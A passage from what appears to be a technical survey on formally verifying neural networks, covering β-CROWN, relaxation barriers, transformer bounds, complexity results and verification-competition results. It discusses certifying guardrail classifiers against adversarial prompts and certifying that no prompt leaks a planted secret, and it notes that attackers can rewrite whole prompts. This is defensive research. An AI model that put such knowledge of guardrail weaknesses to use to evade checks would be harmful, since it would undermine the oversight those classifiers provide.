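β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, repairs this with one extra variable, β ≥ 0, for each split. In the case a ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βa from the expression. For every input that belongs to the case, βa is zero or positive, so subtracting it can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With α = 0 and β = 1, the expression a − βa is 0 everywhere, which restores the correct bound. Mathematically, β is a Lagrange multiplier, a price for violating the constraint. The verifier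 tunes the βs by gradient steps along with the αs, and any non-negative values are safe.

These variables also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the network had a third neuron with input c = x₁ + 0.5. If a and b are both on, then x₁ = (a + b)/2 is at least 0 and c is at least 0.5, so "a on, b on, c off" is impossible. Plain CROWN would keep bounding this empty case over the full square. It might never discard the case, and would then run out of neurons to split, with no counterexample to find. β-CROWN can add β(c − (a + b)/2) to a lower bound on any score. This term equals 0.5β everywhere, so the bound grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier discards the case.

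Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound is incomplete if its bounds cannot detect contradictory splits, so their tool called a linear-program solver where necessary to check for them. Wang and colleagues later proved that β-CROWN with branching on ReLUs is complete without that solver. Once every unstable neuron is fixed as active or inactive, each case is a linear problem, and the best βs solve it exactly.

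### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives a bound of 4/3 for x₁ ≤ 0 and 8/3 for x₁ ≥ 0. Halving the range of x₂ in the second case then gives a bound of 2.5 on each side, which is just low enough to finish. The tree again has five cases.

For a threshold of 2.1, though, the neuron splits above would be enough, since their bounds are all 2. The input splits would have to continue near the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), where one of the neurons changes sign. The bound there approaches 2 as the boxes shrink but never reaches it.

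The number of inputs usually determines whether it is better to split inputs or neurons. Input splitting suits controllers with few inputs, because a few cuts shrink the region in every direction and stabilise many neurons at once. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Splitting neurons avoids this, although it can still require 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons. It also works best for ReLUs. A sigmoid stays curved after a split, so splitting reduces the approximation error without eliminating it.

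Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition tool PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while another, CORA, splits both at the same time. A guardrail classifier's backbone works on vectors with thousands of entries, which favours splitting neurons unless the developer chooses a region that varies in only a few directions.

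### Many cases at once

Most complete verifiers before 2020 bounded each case with a linear-program solver. These solvers give good bounds, but they run mainly on CPUs and handle cases more or less one at a time. CROWN's backward pass is a series of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. A verifier can stack thousands of cases into one large multiplication and bound them together. Xu and colleagues also split on several neurons at once, so there were always enough cases to fill the GPU. Their tool was about 30 times faster than a basic verifier that used linear programs.

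Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier tools on 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour each. A verifier based on linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN took 118 seconds, examined about 208,000 cases and timed out on 3%. It therefore examined over 1,700 cases a second, compared with roughly one every two seconds for the linear-program verifier. Much of the difference comes from running β-CROWN on a GPU, which a linear-program solver cannot easily use.

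The order of the splits still matters. An older rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. The rule behind the 118-second result computes actual bounds for the few splits with the highest estimates, then chooses among them. With BaBSR alone, β-CROWN needed about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

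Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found a limit to how tight the bounds from one large family of methods can be, so improving these bounds may not make branching unnecessary. All of these methods replace each ReLU separately with a convex region around its graph. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which makes the resulting problem easy to solve.

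For a single ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle formed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and the upper line from CROWN. No method in the family can give a tighter bound than using this triangle for every neuron. In the example, the triangles allow both ReLUs to equal 1.5 at the input (1, 0), although each is really 1, so the best bound the family can give is 3. Salman and colleagues also proved that a seemingly different approach, which starts from the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, has the same limit.

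To see how much this matters in practice, they computed the best bound in the family for a range of image classifiers, which meant solving a linear program for every neuron and took more than 22 years of processor time. One digit classifier had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1. An attack found errors for 15.9% of the test images. A fast method from the family could not rule out errors for 71.3% of them, and the best possible method in the family could not for 61.6%. With an hour per image, the MIP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues showed that the true share with errors was between 16.3% and 34.4%, so most of the images that the relaxation left undecided were safe.

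The gap was much smaller for a classifier of the same size trained to keep such bounds tight. Its exact error rate was 14.5%, and the best relaxation gave 17.2%. The barrier is therefore most serious for networks trained without verification in mind, which presumably include most deployed guardrail classifiers and reward models.

### Getting past the barrier

One way around the limit is to relax each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this with a tighter region that takes account of a neuron's individual inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can't exceed 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can't exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives s ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splits. A neuron with many inputs has a huge number of such inequalities, so a practical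 method has to select the useful ones.

Several neurons can also be constrained jointly. In the example, a + b = 2x₁, so the two neurons cannot both be near their maximum, and ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2. Tools such as PRIMA compute such constraints for small groups of neurons in the hidden layers.

Branching also escapes the limit, because each split removes one triangle. Cutting planes help branches share what the search has established. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. GCP-CROWN can take these inequalities from a MIP solver, and BICCOS derives them from branches the verifier has already closed, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe. For example, NeuralSAT's rule "3 is on or 7 is off" becomes the inequality z₃ ≥ z₇ in the on-off variables of the MIP encoding. The rule takes effect only once the search fixes one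 of the two neurons, while the inequality tightens the bounds even in branches where both are undecided.

The table shows what these methods contribute on one digit classifier, which was trained on adversarial examples. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) measured the last row later, on different hardware, in *Clip-and-Verify*.

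| Method | Images certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite programming, a tighter and much slower relaxation | 43.4% | Over 20 hours |
| PRIMA (multi-neuron constraints) | 44.5% | 136 seconds |
| β-CROWN with branching | 70.5% | 21 seconds |
| Branching with BICCOS cuts | 76.0% | 7 seconds |

No method could have certified more than 76.5% of the images, because the classifier got the rest wrong or an attack succeeded on them. Branching with loose, fast bounds certified far more images than the tightest relaxations did, and adding the cuts closed most of the remaining gap to 76.5%.

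Clip-and-Verify uses information that earlier verifiers discarded. The first bound in the example, s ≤ x₁ + 2, doesn't prove the property for the full region, but it does prove s ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip the region to x₁ between 0.5 and 1. There, a and b lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line for a becomes 0.8(a + 0.5), and the new bound is s ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8. This is at most 2.4, which proves the property without splitting.

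This version, which Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping, always shrinks the region to a smaller box and takes very little computation. Their complete clipping also keeps the slanted boundary and uses it to tighten the limits on individual neurons. It doesn't need a linear-program solver. With one constraint, it finds the best value of a single multiplier, and with several, it improves one multiplier at a time. In their test, a commercial solver took over 880 times as long to reach similar accuracy. Splitting a neuron adds constraints of the same kind, so clipping works with either type of branching.

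The savings depend heavily on the problem. On one benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each case took longer. On another benchmark, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time. The gains for image classifiers were modest. On one benchmark where at most 157 properties could be certified, adding clipping to a verifier that already used BICCOS cuts raised the number certified from 138 to 144. Clipping made the most difference on a large drone-control problem, which the verifier solved in about 29 hours with complete clipping. It could not finish in three days with relaxed clipping or none.

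## Can the same methods handle transformers?

The networks in the earlier examples consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. Modern reward models and guardrail classifiers are transformers, which also multiply input-dependent values together, take exponentials and divide. Bound propagation can handle these operations, but its bounds become much looser. Exact search is harder to extend to transformers, and the one exact encoding described below works only for a tiny transformer whose hardest-to-encode parts have been replaced.

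### Why the problem stops being piecewise linear

A transformer layer receives one vector per token. Its attention step multiplies each vector by three fixed weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For tokens i and j, it then computes:

1. A score, Sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries.
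2. A weight, Aᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ)/Σₘ exp(Sᵢₘ). This function is the softmax, which makes the weights for each token i positive and makes them add up to 1.
3. An output for token i, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, which is a weighted average of the values.

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation.

When the input varies over a region, the queries, keys and values vary with it. Steps 1 and 3 then multiply two unknowns, while step 2 and layer normalisation divide by one. Fixing every neuron as on or off reduces the verification of a ReLU network to a linear program, but in a transformer these nonlinear operations remain. For example, if q and k both equal some input x, their product is x², which is not linear on any interval, however small. A verifier that has fixed every ReLU in a transformer can therefore still lack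 an exact answer, so the completeness proof for β-CROWN does not extend to transformers.

### Bounding a product

The first verifier for transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It extends the linear bounds of CROWN by enclosing each product between two planes. Suppose q lies between l_q and u_q, and k between l_k and u_k. Then (q − l_q)(u_k − k) can't be negative, because neither factor is. Multiplying out gives an upper plane:

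qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k

Starting from (u_q − q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 gives a second one:

qk ≤ l_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·l_k

If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the two planes are q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1:

| (q, k) | True product | q − k + 1 | −q + k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each plane is exact at one of the corners where the product is −1 and off by 4 at the other. At the centre, both planes give 1, but the product is 0. No other upper-bounding plane could do better there, because the product is 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a plane that is at least 1 at those points is also at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

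The gap at the centre is a quarter of the product of the widths of q's and k's ranges. Splitting each range in half therefore cuts the gap to a quarter of its previous size, but the gap never reaches zero while both numbers can vary.

An attention score adds up many such products. With 64 entries per vector, each between −1 and 1, the planes allow a dot product as high as 64 when every entry is 0, although the true value is 0. Dividing by √64 reduces this bound to 8. The softmax then takes the exponential, so the upper bound becomes about 2,981, while the true value is 1.

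Shi and colleagues wanted the plane with the smallest total gap over the whole rectangle. They used the first plane everywhere because the two planes tie on this measure.

They also had to handle attention, which links every token to every other and so makes CROWN's backward pass slow. Their verifier carries linear bounds forwards through attention and backwards through the other layers. On small test models, this took about 26 seconds, compared with 140 for a fully backward pass, and gave almost identical results. A fully forward pass took 12 seconds but certified much smaller regions.

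### Bounding softmax and layer normalisation

Shi and colleagues break the softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential curves upwards, so a chord joining its ends lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The reciprocal of a positive number also curves upwards, so a chord and a tangent bound it too. For the final product, they use the planes again.

The exponentials are summed in a denominator, so their lower bounds have to stay positive. If the lower bound on the sum reached zero, its reciprocal would have no upper bound. Suppose a score S lies between −2 and 2. The tangent to e^S at S = 0 is 1 + S, which is −1 at S = −2. Shi and colleagues therefore move the tangent point left, in this example to −1.01. The new tangent is positive over the whole range, but at S = 2 it gives 1.46, while the true value is 7.39.

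Bounding these pieces separately also drops the constraint that the weights add up to 1. A later verifier by Bonaert and colleagues (2021) restores it.

Layer normalisation is even harder to bound tightly. In a vector with only two entries, subtracting the mean makes the entries equal and opposite, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them 1 and −1, so the true output never exceeds 1. But if a verifier uses only the fact that each centred entry lies between −1 and 1, it has to allow for both entries, and therefore the standard deviation, being near zero. Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation is at least 0.001, and the verifier's bound on the output is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000.

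Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training models whose layer normalisation leaves out the division. They tested one-layer models that labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For each model, they found the largest change to one word's embedding that they could certify would not change the label, and compared it with the distance to the nearest word that would. With standard layer normalisation, the certified change was 0.13% of that distance on average. Without the division, it was 48%. Accuracy barely changed, at 91.7% and 91.5%. To get this benefit for an existing guardrail classifier, a developer would have to change its architecture and retrain it.

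### How the gaps grow with depth

A loose bound in one layer widens the ranges of the queries and keys in the next. Since the gap for a product grows with the product of the two widths, doubling both ranges makes it four times as large. The results of Shi and colleagues for Yelp models without the division show the effect. The table gives average distances in embedding space:

| Layers | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
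|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The nearest harmful word is about equally far away in all three models, so the deeper ones don't seem to be more fragile. But the certified distance falls from 48% of that distance to 7%. It falls less on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, from 69% to 29%. These percentages may understate how good the bounds are, because a harmful change that matches no real word could lie closer than the nearest harmful word. The averages also come from only ten test sentences per model.

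*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) computed worst-case bounds for a language model of more realistic size, TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. Each bound limits how much one layer can magnify a change in its input. For the five layers reported, the bounds ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000, and their product is about 10²⁷. The measured magnification was far smaller. In one experiment, an edit to the sixteenth layer changed that layer's output by up to 4.26, and the change at the end of the network, six layers later, was at most 42.23. The bounds are valid but far too loose to be useful for certifying a score.

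*BlockCert* also issues certificates for the decoder-only models TinyLlama, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-3B. In this design, which is the usual one for chatbots, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The certificates record how closely a re-implemented layer matches the original on a few traced prompts. They cover no other inputs, so they don't provide the kind of guarantee that an UNSAT answer does.

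### An exact encoding for a modified transformer

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) takes an exact approach by replacing the network's softmax with sparsemax, which also gives weights that add up to 1 but uses no exponentials. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold t from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing t so that the total is 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, t is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

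Sparsemax is piecewise linear. For a given set of weights above zero, t is the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by how many there are. The encoding uses one set of 0-or-1 variables to sort the scores and another to mark which scores count towards t. Big-M constraints switch the markers on and off, as they do for ReLUs. Liao and colleagues also left the division out of layer normalisation.

The products of unknowns remain, so the result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which allows such products in its constraints. Solvers typically bound each product with planes like those above and keep splitting the variables' ranges until the gap is negligible, so the answer is exact up to a small numerical tolerance.

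The transformer had one layer and about 1,600 neurons. It used one second of driving data to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. The input had ten time steps with 14 measurements each. Although the solver could change only the last step, the program had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones.

On five test cases, a plain version of the search took 2,367 seconds on average, with a one-hour limit per case. Two improvements cut this to 223 seconds. The first computes tighter ranges for the attention weights, using the fact that a weight is lowest when its own score is lowest and all the other scores are highest. The second searches close to the original input first and moves outwards only if it finds no counterexample.

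Liao and colleagues then compared transformers with similar-sized ReLU networks that had no attention. They trained five networks of each kind and checked each on 20 inputs. All 100 checks of the plain networks gave a certificate, compared with 69 of the 100 checks of the transformers. The transformers were generally more accurate on this task, however. The exact method could show a real difference in robustness, which loose bounds might have hidden or falsely suggested. But these transformers were thousands of times smaller than a small language model and used a kind of attention that mainstream language models do not use.

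### Combining the two planes

More recent work has improved the bounds for ordinary softmax transformers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, present a method called BuFFeT that uses both upper planes for each product. Call them U₁ and U₂. The smaller of the two is always a valid bound and is tighter than either alone, but it has a crease where the planes cross, so it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU:

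min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

The verifier can now treat the crease like any other ReLU and replace it with a line of slope α between 0 and 1. The result is again a plane:

(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂

Setting α to 0 gives the plane that Shi and colleagues always used, and setting it to 1 gives the other. Values in between can give a tighter bound than either plane. Suppose a network's weights make k equal to −q, with q between −1 and 1. The true product is −q², which is never above 0. The first plane becomes 2q + 1 and the second becomes 1 − 2q, and each can reach 3. With α = ½, the q terms cancel and the bound is 1 everywhere.

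BuFFeT has two versions. The fast one sets each α to 0 or 1 with CROWN's area rule, which compares how far U₁ − U₂ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. If the verifier computes these two distances from the separate ranges of q and k, they are always equal, so the rule provides no basis for choosing between the planes. The rule can help only if the verifier has a tighter range for U₁ − U₂. The slower version adjusts all the αs by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs, and stops as soon as the bound proves the property.

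Liu and colleagues tested both on ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on Yelp and five on SST. Each set of five included transformers with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each classifier had 140 tasks, or 1,400 in total. In each task, the verifier searched for the largest change to one word's embedding that provably left the label unchanged. The baseline was the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues.

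For one-layer models, the results were close to the baseline. With six layers, the slower version certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline did, and the fast version up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The slower version did worse than the baseline on only one task, and the fast version on several.

The fast version took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and the slower one took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. For the six-layer SST model, the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes on two GPUs.

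A smaller experiment suggests typical gains can be modest. Liu and colleagues fixed the size of the change for a three-layer SST model and measured the guaranteed margin between the right and wrong labels. The slower version of BuFFeT raised that margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax bound, published by Wei and colleagues in 2023, raised it by 1.18%, and using both raised it by 1.61%.

BuFFeT is still incomplete, and branching on its new ReLUs would not make it complete. Branching would give the verifier the better of the two planes at every point, but both planes are off by 1 at the centre of the worked example. Only splitting the ranges of q or k could shrink that error.

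### What complexity theory says about transformers

A developer might want to know whether any text gets past a guardrail classifier. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study this question for encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return a result. They ask whether there is an input that a given encoder accepts.

With no limit on the length of the text or the precision of the arithmetic, it is undecidable whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one text, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every encoder. Sälzer and colleagues prove this using a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles whose neighbours must match. They show how to build, for any set of tiles, a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly those texts that spell out a valid tiling. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid tiling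 exists, so none can decide for every such encoder whether it accepts a text.

The undecidability proof uses hardmax, a version of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and leaves the softmax case open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that extends undecidability to softmax when precision is finite but has no upper limit.

Real classifiers have a maximum text length and store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that either restriction makes the question decidable:

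- With a length limit, an algorithm could in principle try every text. The problem is NP-complete if running time may grow with the limit itself, so it is about as hard as verifying a ReLU network.
- With fixed-precision arithmetic, an encoder can distinguish only so many situations. If it accepts a very long text, it also accepts a shorter one with some stretches cut out, so the search can stop at a length that is at most exponential in the size of the model. The general problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which provably rules out any method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

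Undecidability is therefore not the practical obstacle for a classifier that reads a text of limited length and returns one score. It matters more for a text monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that softmax transformers that reason step by step can carry out any computation. If such a monitor can write without limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will reach a verdict, or which one.

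*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies the problem of certifying that no prompt in a stated set makes a language model reveal a secret, with limits on the length of prompts and outputs. It is easy to check that a given prompt leaks the secret, but certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for showing that no solution exists. This holds even for some models with two attention layers and one attention head in each. A head is one copy of the attention calculation, and most models run many side by side.

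They also found an easy case, in which only the last layer attends to the whole prompt, that layer has a single head, and each earlier layer attends to only a few neighbouring tokens. In the simplest version, with no earlier layers and a fixed query, the score is c + A/B, where c is a constant and A and B are sums with one term per token. B is always positive, so the score is above zero exactly when A + cB is. A + cB is also a sum with one term per token, so an algorithm can pick the worst token for each position separately. With a second head, the score becomes c + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Clearing the fractions then produces products of sums, so the worst token at one position depends on the tokens at all the others.

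If a set of prompts is small enough, a developer can run the model on all of them instead of relying on theory. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and ran each model on all 4,096 prompts in a set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases.

### How far these models are from deployed ones

Liu and colleagues verified ten models, each with at most six layers, while TinyLlama, a small chat model by current standards, has 22. They built eight of the ten, and those eight used layer normalisation without the division step. All ten used ReLUs in their feed-forward layers, where many language models use smooth functions.

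All ten were also encoders, whereas many guardrail classifiers and reward models have decoder-only backbones. The same bounds apply to a decoder-only classifier that returns one score, because it uses the same products, exponentials and divisions, with some of the links between tokens removed. Size and depth are larger obstacles than the decoder-only design. Generating text is a different problem, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input.

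The regions were also small. In each task, one word's embedding could move a short distance while the rest of the sentence stayed fixed. Shi and colleagues also let two words change at once, which roughly halved the certified distance for three-layer models. An attacker trying to get past a guardrail classifier, however, can rewrite the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, so even a proof may cover few sentences that anyone would write.

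## How large a network can be checked today?

Whether a verifier can check a network depends less on the network's size than on what it computes and how much of its input can vary. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool solved all 18 problems about the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 problems about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

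### The competition results

Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on the regular track's 24 benchmarks, which had 3,373 instances in total, and ran six more benchmarks in an extended track. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits, which averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per instance in the regular track. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost. The winning team's machine had a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

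A correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150 points, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guesses were right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounding and branching methods described earlier, came first with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 certificates. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

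SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows roughly how much the more elaborate methods add. It runs a gradient attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never branches. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but produced only 544 certificates.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks under the same scoring rules. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular instances, with 1,082 counterexamples and 1,493 certificates. It has won every year since 2021, according to Zhou and colleagues and the 2026 results. The higher total in 2026 does not measure progress, because the regular track had grown by eight benchmarks.

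The 94% also depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved every one of these instances. Without safeNLP, its success rate is 91%. The collision-avoidance networks are a better measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex needed days of computing to check a single property of these networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN finished many of them in about two seconds.

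### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
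| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 has by far the most parameters, but only one pixel can change in some of its regions. Its first layer computes about 3.2 million numbers, and a single pixel can affect at most 576 of them. The effect spreads in later layers, but a small change leaves most neurons on the same side of zero. About three quarters of the weights are in one layer with only 4,096 neurons. Extra weights slow each matrix multiplication but don't give the verifier more neurons to split.

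The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers each, but all 3,072 input values can change at once, by up to 1/255 of their range. The benchmark uses simplified networks, with batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation shifts and scales its inputs by stored constants, so it is linear and adds no error to the bounds.

The team also removed instances that an attack or a basic CROWN-like method could settle, so the success rate of 123 out of 200 is for harder cases. Another tool, ACT, reported certificates for all 200. However, the benchmark contains few if any known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to reveal whether a tool issues false certificates.

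### What makes a network hard to check

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number, as Tjeng and colleagues had already found. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Such a rewrite is easy to construct. Suppose a neuron's input a always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and needs no split, but its output a also equals

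2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a).

Both new neurons switch at a = 2, so both are unstable. With three times the usual time limit, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 rewritten problems, but Bright, a newer branch-and-bound tool, solved only 82.

The number of inputs also matters. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain transformer layers, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. The lattice networks have only two inputs and mostly zero weights, and even SobolBox, which works by sampling inputs, gave the right answer on all 32 instances.

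A wide input region can make even a very small network hard to verify. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, but the verifier has to prove that the controller is stable across a whole band of flight states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck certified any of these instances. PyRAT, which came third overall, found eight counterexamples but certified no instances.

The type of nonlinearity matters too. The traffic-sign classifiers use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. When the function's input could fall on either side of zero, a tiny change can move the output by 2, so the bounds are loose. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for these networks, but no tool certified any of the 45 instances. Some of the regions were also large, which may be part of the reason.

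Depth makes all of this worse, because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer.

### Memory

Verifying a network can take far more memory than running it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to split this memory load across two GPUs, using two methods for training large models.

Tensor parallelism divides each layer's neurons between GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested it on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has just over a billion weights. The peak memory needed to compute bounds fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. The test did not measure whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything.

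This method's bounds are less accurate for deeper networks because it relies on interval bounds for some hidden neurons. With one divided pair of layers, the final bounds agreed with the single-GPU bounds to about seven decimal places. The error was between 2.5 and 5.6 with two pairs, and reached the 792 mentioned earlier with three.

Fully sharded data parallelism instead stores half of each layer's weights on each GPU and assembles the full layer just before using it. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Sharding cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. For an eight-layer network with 4,096 neurons per layer, the peak fell from 16.7 to 10.2 GB.

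Neither method solves the memory problem in branch and bound, where α-CROWN's adjustable slopes take up most of the space. All cases share one copy of the weights, but each case needs a separate set of slopes for each output the verifier bounds. A digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights needed 212 MB for batches of 512 cases and 1,537 MB for batches of 4,096. Dividing its weights between two GPUs slightly increased the memory each one used, because communication took another 4 MB.

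The same was true of larger networks. An image classifier with 95 MB of weights needed over 4 GB for slopes. One of the competition's vision transformers has only 0.3 MB of weights, but searching 78 cases needed about 1 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the slopes across GPUs.

### Making networks easier to check

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, which is called certified training. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the competition. Kaulen trained them with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on attacked images with the loss that interval bounds allow. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. "Certified" is the share of images that the network is proven to classify correctly under every allowed change.

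| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

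Verification rarely timed out on the networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, but these networks misclassified more than 40% of images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often misclassify fewer than 5%. A guardrail classifier that lost this much accuracy would be useless, although the loss could be different for text.

Complete verification still takes a lot of computing time, even after certified training. Across the six networks, 2,994 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing in total. The time-outs also leave it unclear whether the standard or the wide network is more robust to changes of 2/255. Depending on how the unresolved cases would turn out, the standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images, and the wide network on between 60.3% and 74.6%.

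Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the output. The verifier never has to split a neuron that has been removed. If the neuron is off over the whole region, removing it doesn't change the output there. Otherwise pruning changes the function, so the certificate applies only to the pruned network. The developer has to deploy that version and accept any loss of accuracy.

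In a compositional proof, the verifier cuts the network into parts and checks each one separately. It proves that the output of the first part always lies in some set, then proves the property for every vector in that set. This makes each problem smaller and leaves the network unchanged, but the result depends on the set. In the two-neuron example, suppose the cut comes just after a and b. If the set only limits a and b to between −2 and 2 each, the verifier can prove only that s is at most 4. If the set also requires |a| + |b| ≤ 2, which is true for every input, the verifier can prove the exact bound of 2. In a deep network, finding a set that is both simple and tight may be as hard as the original problem.

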